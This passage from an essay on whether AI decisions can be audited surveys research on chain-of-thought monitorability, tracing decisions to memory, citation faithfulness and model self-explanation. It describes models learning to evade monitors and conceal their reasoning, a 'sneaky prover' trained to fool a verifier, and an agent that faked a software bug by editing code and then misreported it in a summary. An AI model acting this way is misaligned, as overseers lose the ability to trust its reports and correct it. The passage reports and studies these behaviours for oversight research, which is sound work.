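Their remedy was a prover-verifier game. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, played one of two roles. The helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the sneaky prover earned them for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. After each round, the team retrained the verifier on the new solutions so that it learned to spot the sneaky prover's mistakes.

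Over several rounds of training, people also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small verifier had checked solutions during training. But the helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues called this shortfall a legibility tax. The training made the solutions easier to check, but not necessarily more faithful to how the model reached its answers.

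### Training for monitorability

More recent work aims at monitorability itself. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of post-training that rewards a chain of thought, Z, for being informative about the model's output, O, given the prompt, X. They measure this by mutual information:

I(Z; O | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

H is an observer's uncertainty about the output, measured in bits. If an observer who has seen only the prompt considers four outputs equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If the chain of thought rules out two of them and leaves the other two equally likely, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the chain of thought supplied 1 bit of information.

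The reward doesn't use any monitor's verdict, which matters because a model trained to satisfy a particular monitor may learn to evade it. Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable after earlier training. The first had been trained in a way that shortened its text, the second had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents. The method improved monitorability in all three. In models without such damage, it made monitors better at predicting unsafe responses and made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer.

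Text can help an observer predict a model's output without explaining it. If the triage assistant wrote "I will put the 61-year-old woman first", an observer would learn what it was about to do but nothing about the ambulance. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to write text that looks monitorable while keeping the ability to conceal its reasoning. Testing with several monitors that weren't used in training is a partial safeguard. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses three fixed monitors to compare models before and after training, which makes it less likely that an improvement reflects a style that suits only one monitor.

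Ordinary training can sometimes make models easier to monitor without a special reward. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Monitorability can rise early in this training, as it did in OpenAI's two large runs. But the gains depended heavily on the training data, and models that became better at reasoning did not necessarily become easier to monitor.

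Both kinds of training change how a model uses its chain of thought, but once the network can do a task without written steps, neither makes those steps necessary again. On such tasks, the model writes out its reasoning only because its training encouraged it to, and later training could weaken that tendency.

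## What persistent memory adds to an explanation

Unlike a chain of thought, a note saved months earlier already exists when the model starts work on a decision, so an auditor can look it up even if the model's reasoning never mentions it. The fourth premise of the hopeful argument is that memory therefore records what a decision rested on. Whether it does depends on where the system keeps its memory and whether anyone can show that the system used a particular part of it.

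In an invented example, a furniture maker uses an AI assistant to choose suppliers. In March the assistant deals with two late deliveries from a supplier called Brightwell and stores something about them in its memory. In October Brightwell offers the lowest price for 5,000 hinges, but the assistant declines the offer. Brightwell complains, and an auditor has to find out why the assistant declined.

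### Three places to keep a memory

The assistant might keep a store of notes outside the network. When a new task arrives, a search program picks the few notes that seem most relevant and adds them to the text the model reads. Many commercial memory products for AI agents work this way.

Alternatively, the network could carry a numerical state forward. This is a list of numbers, usually of fixed size, which the network updates with everything it reads:

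new state = f(old state, new input)

Because the list doesn't grow, the network has to compress its past to fit.

Experience could also change the network's weights. Engineers might retrain the assistant on the company's records, or the network might adjust some of its own weights while it runs.

| Where the memory is | What the auditor can read | What she can remove to test its effect | What she can't trace |
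|---|---|---|---|
| Store of notes | The March note, with its date and source | That note alone | Whether the model used the note, until she tests it |
| Numerical state | Numbers, from which a probe might recover "unreliable supplier" | The whole state, or whatever the probe detects | Which deliveries produced the numbers |
| Changed weights | Weights, and the model's answers to questions about Brightwell | Every change since the last saved copy of the network | Which record changed which weights |

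In his Brown lecture slides, LeCun draws memory as a separate component of the system he wants to build, but he doesn't specify whether it would hold readable notes or numbers. An auditor's job would be very different in the two cases.

### Deleting the note and rerunning the decision

Suppose the assistant keeps notes, and the auditor finds one from March that reads "Brightwell late twice, avoid." The note is a plausible reason for the decision, but the fact that the search retrieved it in October shows only that the model had access to it. To learn whether the note affected the decision, she removes it and reruns the decision with everything else unchanged.

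A single rerun isn't enough, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. *ConMem* (2026), which compares responses with and without a particular memory, warns that some of the variation has nothing to do with memory. So the auditor runs the decision 20 times each way. If the assistant declines Brightwell 18 times with the note and 4 times without it,

effect = P(decline | note present) − P(decline | note removed) = 90% − 20% = 70 points

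*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses the same kind of difference to score whether a document caused a claim that cites it. If the assistant had still declined 17 times without the note, the auditor would need another explanation.

She also has to control the search. If she deletes the note from the store and lets the assistant search again, a different note may take its place, and she will have changed two things at once. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by fixing the set of retrieved notes before removing any. The test then shows only what the model would have decided in October if that note had been missing from the set. It can't establish what would have happened if nobody had saved the note in March, because the company might then have ordered from Brightwell in May, and the store would now contain notes about that order too.

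The test can miss a note's effect when another note duplicates it. Suppose the accounts department added a note in June with the same complaint. If the auditor removes only one of the notes, the assistant still declines 90% of the time, so neither note seems to matter. Removing both lowers the figure to 20%. Yang and colleagues prove that removing one note at a time always shows zero effect when each note can fully substitute for the other.

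Their remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a group. It adds the notes in random order and averages the change that each one makes. Whichever Brightwell note comes first raises the chance of declining by 70 points, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes first half the time, so each gets

(½ × 70) + (½ × 0) = 35 points

To test this, Yang and colleagues planted false notes in an agent's memory and kept 745 cases in which they confirmed that the notes caused errors. Removing one note at a time identified 68.3% of the false notes that acted alone, but only 12.3% of those with a duplicate. Averaging over 16 random orders found 83.2% of both kinds, but identified exactly the right set of notes in only 47% of all cases. The team could measure how much each note hurt accuracy because they knew the correct answers. The auditor doesn't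 know whether declining Brightwell was correct, but she could apply the same method to the probability of declining.

These reruns take time. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that existing methods of this kind work after the fact, which makes them hard to use on a live system. It adds that tracing behaviour to parts of the network can't identify which retrieved memory caused it.

### Citing a record without relying on it

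The auditor could skip this work if the assistant cited the note and she could trust the citation. Many systems cite their sources. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds documents, and a language model uses them to answer, citing the document that supports each statement.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from its weights and then cite any document that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. A reader can't detect it by checking the citation, because the document does support the statement.

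They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to give answers with citations. The model answered real users' questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The stray phrase was not evidence for anything, so the model should not have cited it.

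The phrase reappeared in 63–70% of the new answers. In those answers, the model cited the passage to which the team had added the phrase 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarise their result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. That figure comes from a single model and from passages altered to make a citation more likely, so it isn't the rate of unfaithful citations in ordinary use. *The Deterministic Horizon* repeats it as if it applied to current systems generally.

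Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller, 7-billion-parameter model and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available.

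Citations moved in this way for 14.0% of statements on the questions that Wallat and colleagues had used, and for 2.9% on a set of questions about web pages. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages the model had already cited for something else, it cited those passages in 79–90% of cases. But it cited them every time without the planted words, because the experiment had selected only passages that the model cited. The earlier figure of 55% may be too high for the same reason.

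Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. On the original questions, the agents' citations moved for 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of statements. Training for accuracy had therefore produced no detectable improvement in how faithful the citations were, although the study could have missed a change smaller than about seven percentage points.

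These experiments show that a model can cite a passage because its words match the answer, but they don't establish where the answer came from. The model could have used the planted words as well as the original passage. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't alter how the model reaches its answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) instead examines how a network produces a citation internally. The deletion test is more direct for the auditor. If the assistant cites the March note but declines Brightwell just as often without it, and no other note contains the same complaint, the citation is unfaithful.

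### Titans and memory in the weights

Other kinds of memory may have no separate record to cite or delete. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a Google Research design in which part of the network learns while the system is running. An ordinary transformer keeps a separate entry for each token in the text it is reading, but it can handle only a limited amount of text at once. The Titans design adds a small network, the memory module, whose weights change as the system reads.

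For each token, the system computes a key k, which works like a label, and a value v, which is the information to store under that label. The memory M should return v when it receives k, so its error is

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The gradient of this error, ∇ℓ, indicates how each weight should change to reduce it. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", because it is large when the input differs from what the memory would have predicted. The memory then updates in two steps:

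Sₜ = η Sₜ₋₁ − θ ∇ℓ

Mₜ = (1 − α) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

θ controls how strongly a new surprise changes the memory. The term with η carries over some of the previous surprise, so details just after a surprising event also affect the memory. α controls forgetting, from 0, where the memory keeps everything it can, to 1, where it is cleared. The system adjusts all three to suit the input. It retrieves information by passing a query through the memory module without changing the weights.

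The paper uses "persistent memory" for a different set of weights, which stay fixed after training. The module that learns during use would keep information about Brightwell's late deliveries until October only if the company saved the module's weights between sessions.

Suppose the memory has a single weight, which stores how many days late Brightwell tends to be and starts at 0. If we leave out η and α and set k to 1 and θ to ¼, each delivery moves the weight halfway to the new value. One delivery that is 8 days late and another that is on time give

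0 → 4 → 2

An on-time delivery followed by one that is 4 days late gives

0 → 0 → 2

An auditor who reads the number 2 can't tell which of these happened. She also can't delete the first delivery, because it has no separate entry. She could restore the memory to its state before March, but that would erase everything stored since. Or she could replay every later input except that delivery, but she would need the original inputs. If the company has kept them, her evidence comes from the archive rather than the memory.

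A numerical state carried forward has the same problem, because each update blends new information with old. The two designs overlap. Behrouz and colleagues describe their memory module as a recurrent model, the standard name for a network that carries a state forward.

The design does improve accuracy. In one test, models had to find a piece of information hidden in about 16,000 tokens of text. A version of Titans that combined the memory module with attention, the mechanism transformers use to look up earlier tokens, succeeded 95.2% of the time. The module alone scored 80.6%, and three earlier recurrent designs scored zero. The models were small, with at most 760 million parameters. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, also found that the memory helped, but that updating only the memory while the rest of the network stayed fixed was not enough for meaningful learning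 during use.

Forgetting and multiple layers both raised a memory module's score on a long-text test, but they also make a memory harder to trace. The full module scored 92.7%. It scored 85.6% when Behrouz and colleagues removed forgetting, which erases old information, and 85.3% when they replaced the module's several layers with a single linear one, in which each item's contribution would have been easier to separate.

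### How much memory improves agents

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured what memory adds to agents that use software tools. In one simulated session, a customer and an agent agreed on a fact, such as the amount of a refund. In a later session, the agent had to act on it. Mishra and Mishra made sure the fact was available nowhere else, so, as intended, agents without memory never succeeded at these tasks. Agents with memory succeeded 55–100% of the time on the easiest ones, depending on the kind of work and the type of memory. Agents without memory completed 83–100% of the tasks that didn't depend on an earlier session.

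Other results are less consistent. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) reports that its memory system consistently improved the work of groups of agents. In *From Language to Action* (2026), memory's effect on robot planning was inconclusive. The agents saved their own judgements of whether each attempt had succeeded, and some were probably wrong. A wrong judgement could be easy to trace and still lead to a bad decision. Memory also works less well as it accumulates. In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), the score of the memory system Mem-0 fell from 40.4 to 19.9 as histories became longer and changed more.

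Few studies also measure traceability. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) compared two memory benchmarks and reports that neither tests whether a memory can be traced to its source or whether it caused a later action.

Mishra and Mishra come closest, because they checked whether agents used what they retrieved. In 55 cases, the search had found the latest value of a fact that had changed, and the agent acted on that value in 30. Since the value appeared nowhere else, those 30 agents must almost certainly have taken it from memory. In the other 25 cases, an auditor who found the correct value among the retrieved notes and assumed that the agent had acted on it would usually have been wrong. (A person who rechecked 100 of the program's judgements agreed with 93. In the other seven, the agent had used the value and the program had missed it.)

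*When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) measures how well a search finds the exact passages an answer needs. Its results suggest that agents answer better when they receive all this evidence, so accuracy and traceability to a source can improve together. But finding the right passages doesn't show that the answer relied on them. Behrouz and colleagues tested Titans for accuracy and speed, but not traceability. No study appears to have compared the accuracy and traceability of searchable notes, numerical states and changed weights, so nobody knows how much accuracy a company would lose by insisting on memory it can audit.

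### The cost of a long history

A sentence can explain the October decision if it depended on one note, but if it depended on 20 notes that affect one another, the auditor may need to know how they work together. Testing every subset of the notes would take 32 runs for five notes and more than a million for 20. Sampling the subsets reduces the number of runs, but she still has to understand the result.

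A long history also makes the decision harder to reproduce. The auditor needs the same version of the model, a list of the notes that the search retrieved, and the notes as they stood on the day of the decision, because the assistant may have edited them since.

Such edits often make the assistant more accurate. On tasks where a fact had changed, Mishra and Mishra found that replacing old values with new ones succeeded 75–100% of the time. Searching all the saved notes succeeded only 35–70% of the time, because the search returned old and new values together with no sign of which was newer. But if Brightwell improves and the assistant changes "late" to "reliable" in November, an auditor in December will find a note that seems to contradict the October decision.

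Agents that reread the full transcripts of earlier sessions did even better with changed facts, at 95–100%, and the transcripts preserved the evidence. However, in one set of customer support tasks, rereading cost nearly twice as much per session as using the store that replaced old values.

Summaries are quicker to read than transcripts, but they discard evidence. A summary might turn "two late deliveries during a port strike, nine on time" into "Brightwell is unreliable". The auditor could delete that sentence, rerun the decision and show that the sentence changed it, but still not know whether the deliveries justified calling Brightwell unreliable. Discarding the wrong details can also reduce accuracy. In Mishra and Mishra's tests, 70–100% of tasks with changed facts succeeded when a language model rewrote the summary after each session, compared with 0–15% when the text was simply cut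 short.

A company can avoid much of this loss by archiving old notes where the assistant's search won't find them. The memory in *CivicBench* (2026) goes further by linking every stored statement to the tool output it came from and keeping unresolved conflicts visible. But *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* warns that exact histories can expose private information, and recommends limits on how long companies keep them. If the furniture maker deleted its records after six months, the March note would be gone before Brightwell made its offer in October, though a summary based on it might still be in use.

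## Whether more capable systems describe themselves more accurately

The furniture maker's auditor could avoid dozens of reruns by asking the assistant why it declined Brightwell, if she could trust the answer. The fifth premise of the hopeful argument is that systems explain their own decisions more accurately as they become more capable.

Evidence from people suggests that greater capability may not bring accurate self-description. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

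Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed experiments in which outsiders, who knew only the situation, guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. They concluded that people often explain their choices with common theories about why anyone would make them. When the common theory is true, the explanation is correct even if the person has no self-knowledge. To show self-knowledge, then, a person has to explain their choices more accurately than an outsider would.

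Researchers at Anthropic found a similar case in 2025 when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the rough size of the sum. A parallel route worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. It had probably learned this explanation from human-written text, separately from learning to add.

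Only mistakes could show that the explanation was false, as with the street map that seemed to explain the taxi network's routes. For example, if the rough estimate were ten too high, the model might answer 105, an error that forgetting to carry would not produce.

### Explanations from larger models

The best evidence that more capable models describe themselves more accurately is *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), by Siegel, Heess and colleagues. They tested 75 models from 13 families on common-sense questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. They added a random adjective or adverb to each question, then checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the new word.

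In one question, an older man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building. A 72-billion-parameter model answered that this didn't establish whether the man was outdoors. When "the building" was changed to "the greyish building", the model gave a 94% probability that he was outdoors. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outside, without mentioning "greyish".

An earlier version of this test counted only how often explanations mentioned the words that had changed an answer. A model could get full marks by repeating the whole question. Siegel and colleagues therefore also counted mentions of words that had made no difference. If a model mentions 70% of the words that changed its answer and 20% of those that didn't, its score is

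(1 + 0.7 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.75

A model that mentions both kinds equally often scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. To calculate the full score, the team asked for explanations of five lengths and combined the results.

Within each model family, larger models scored higher, and scores also rose with accuracy on the questions themselves. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports the same trend on a different test, in which a model edits a text so that its own answer should change. The share of edits that changed the answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) reports more mixed results from a similar test on older models. Llama 2 and Mistral were consistently faithful only about film reviews.

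Larger models' explanations were therefore more faithful on these tests, but an outsider guessing at the models' reasons might have done as well. Siegel and colleagues point out that on common-sense tasks, an accurate model's real reasons are probably the ones people would find plausible. As a model improves, irrelevant words like "greyish" should affect its answers less and relevant ones more. A model that had only learned to give sensible-sounding reasons would then be right about its own reasons more often. The editing test has the same weakness, because changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" in a film review would reverse any competent model's verdict. The 2026 study also found that the more faithful explanations were closer to the reasons people gave, which would be expected whether or not the models had any self-knowledge.

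This kind of improvement is useful for ordinary questions, but it is less reassuring about influences that a person wouldn't guess or approve of, such as the hints that models left out of their written reasoning. Siegel and colleagues warn that tests on ordinary tasks could therefore overestimate faithfulness. They suggest using questions with several plausible routes to an answer and checking whether the model's explanation identifies the route it took.

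### Planting a concept inside a model

A model can also describe itself correctly because of what it has read. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to say so. Similarly, a newer model that had read about Claude 3.5 Haiku might say that it adds by two parallel routes, even if its own network did something else. To rule out such cases, Lindsey requires a description to be grounded, which means it must change if the internal state it describes were different.

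To test this, he changed the internal state himself. He recorded a model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern that represented the concept. In a new conversation, he told the model that he could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one. He added the pattern at one layer while the model replied. The model passed if it said yes and named the concept. It had to report the thought before using the word, because otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own reply.

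At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time, and Claude Opus 4 did about as well. Other Claude models passed less often. In 100 trials with nothing planted, none of the released models claimed to detect a thought, so the passes are unlikely to have been luck. But the models usually failed, as in one reply after Lindsey planted "ocean": "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

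Lindsey also checked whether the pattern simply made the model say yes to anything. He planted the same concepts during unrelated questions whose usual answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought only because that let it talk about the concept, so he told Opus 4.1 it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still passed 18% of 50 trials.

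The model did much worse when it wasn't told what to look for. When the question was only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, planting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, also performed best, which supports the idea that more capable systems describe themselves more accurately. But capability didn't strongly predict performance among the other models. None of the base models Lindsey tested identified planted concepts more often than it raised false alarms, which suggests that post-training matters a great deal.

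Even a report grounded in a model's internal state can be wrong about causes. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply to an unrelated prompt, then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When he also planted the pattern for bread in the model's internal activity before that reply, the model said it had meant to say "bread". The model evidently used its earlier internal state to answer, but Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

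*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) follows up on this work with a prompt that tells the model half the trials are controls. The paper grades noticing a planted concept separately from naming it, since a model might be able to do one without the other.

### Training models to explain their own computations

Developers could also train models directly to describe themselves accurately. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on a model and used the results as training examples. In one experiment, they gave Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and recorded whether removing the hint changed its answer, and to what. In another, they replaced part of a model's activity on a sentence about Paris with its activity on a similar sentence about Rome, and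 recorded how the model's predicted next word changed.

They trained a copy of Qwen to predict these results in words. For comparison, they trained a different model of the same size, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same examples.

| What the model had to predict about Qwen | Qwen, untrained | Llama, trained | Qwen, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing a hint | 9% | 58% | 83% |
| Effect of replacing internal activity | 5% | 54% | 64% |

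The percentages are the share of descriptions that were exactly right. Without training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the team had chosen the questions so that it changed in about half. After training, Qwen was clearly more accurate than the outsider, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would have had to be to show self-knowledge.

The hint result may have a simpler explanation, though. The trained copy might have answered the question again as if the hint weren't there, and reported that answer. Because it was a copy of Qwen, its answer would usually have matched Qwen's. Such predictions would be useful to an auditor, but the copy could make them without knowing how the hint had acted inside the network.

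A third task comes closer to describing the network itself. The models had to say what kind of text, such as names of cities, activates a given internal pattern. The team compared their descriptions with existing labels for patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. That model scored 76 out of 100 after training, compared with 40 for the best of five attempts without training. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, scored 74 at best. On a harder test, which used the network's whole activity at a given point instead of single patterns, the smaller model scored 50 and the larger one 34. Two close relatives of the smaller model did about as well as it did. Similarity to the network therefore mattered more than general ability, so greater capability alone may not bring better self-description.

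The trained copy describes the original model, and training may have changed how the copy itself works. Developers also have to run the experiments first to get correct answers to train on. Li and colleagues recommend checking the descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### What a model can put into words

A model might describe some parts of its processing well and have no access to the rest. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts that Claude models can report. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the network's activity would affect the words the model produced then or later, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. If h is the activity at that layer, J is the average effect, and W converts activity at the last layer into scores for words, then

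word scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The norm function rescales the activity, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This produces a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say if the occasion arises. The team calls the set of activity patterns linked to these words the J-space.

In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The internal pattern for "Soccer" ranked high just before the model output "Soccer". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "Rugby", its answer changed to "Rugby".

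They then recorded the network's full pattern for each concept, much as Lindsey had, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. When they replaced it with another concept's J-space part, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they replaced the remainder instead, at equal strength, this happened in 5% of trials. That effect disappeared when they stopped the remainder from changing the J-space at later layers.

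The team chose J-space patterns for their effect on the model's words, but the patterns also affect reasoning that the model never writes down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. When the team replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. This suggests that a model could report some of the real intermediate steps in its reasoning if asked.

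The network outside the J-space can still guide behaviour. The team showed the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model said French when asked to name the language, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

In another test, the model continued a passage and broke its lines at about the right width, although no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the team asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but left the line breaks where they were. The model's answer therefore relied on a different representation from the one that controlled its line breaks. Normally the two agree, but if they differed, asking the model about line length might not reveal it.

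According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), under 10% of the network's internal activity belongs to the J-space, which has room for a few dozen concepts at once. These limits may help to explain the addition case, although the team didn't test this. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the J-space in that order. A model might therefore be able to report each subtotal but not how it added the numbers. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people, similarly, are aware of many results of their thinking but not of the process that produced them.

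The method probably misses some of what models can report, because it finds only concepts that the model can express in a single token and doesn't show how those concepts relate to one another. A concept that people have no word for wouldn't appear under its own name. *J-Space*, a blog post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, which other researchers can inspect. The fifth premise holds only if models can report more of what drives their answers as they improve, and these experiments don't establish that.

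Training can make models more honest about what they have done. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one by editing the code, then asked for a progress summary. They trained a copy of the model to give principled reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them, but never trained it on the summaries. On a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after this training. The model could read about the fabrication in the transcript, so the training improved its honesty rather than its knowledge of its own network.

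### Whether the explanation helps people predict the model

An explanation that leaves out most of the network's processing could still be useful if it helped people predict what the model would do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced a test of this called counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. Someone who believes this explanation will expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled them about the model.

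The test measures an explanation's generality and precision. Generality is the variety of questions for which a person can use the explanation to infer the model's answer, and precision is how often those inferences are right. The 2023 study found that precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to give explanations that people like might not make its behaviour easier to predict.

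High precision doesn't prove that an explanation helped, because people may have been able to predict the answers without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore has people and language models make predictions both with and without explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same comparison, which amounts to

benefit = share predicted correctly with the explanation − share predicted correctly without it

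If someone correctly predicts 80% of a model's answers without an explanation and 84% with one, the explanation adds only four percentage points.

As models become more accurate, people who know the subject can predict more of their answers without an explanation. Anyone who knows about birds, for example, can predict the answers of a model that is always right about them. An explanation can even make those predictions worse. If a weak model says that all birds can fly and then gets penguins wrong, a person can use its explanation to predict the mistake. If a stronger model gives the same rule but gets penguins right, a person who trusts the rule will predict its answer wrongly. Better answers can therefore make a model easier to predict overall but its explanations less precise.

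### Persuasion without self-knowledge

More capable models may also give more convincing explanations, whether or not the explanations are true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), co-written by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the humans included world championship debaters who could choose their issues, research them beforehand and win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

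The AI's advantage seems to have come from producing more information, faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

The study didn't ask AI systems to explain their own outputs, so what follows is an inference. A system that can quickly produce many relevant facts in favour of a charity could probably do the same for its own answer. If a stronger version of the purchasing assistant were asked why it declined Brightwell, it might cite delivery statistics, industry norms and the cost of a stopped production line. All of this could be true and persuasive even if the assistant had declined for some other reason. It would need to know about suppliers and what buyers find convincing to give a persuasive explanation, but a faithful one would require access to whatever had changed its decision, which might lie outside the part of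 the network that it can put into words.

Ordinary training may make the plausibility of models' explanations grow faster than their faithfulness, even if both improve with model size. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their replies, and a rater can judge in seconds whether an explanation sounds right, but checking whether it is faithful takes experiments like those that Li and colleagues ran. No study described here measures the two rates on a common scale. Researchers could compare them by scoring explanations from successive models on how many people believe each one and on whether removing the stated reason changes the model's answer.
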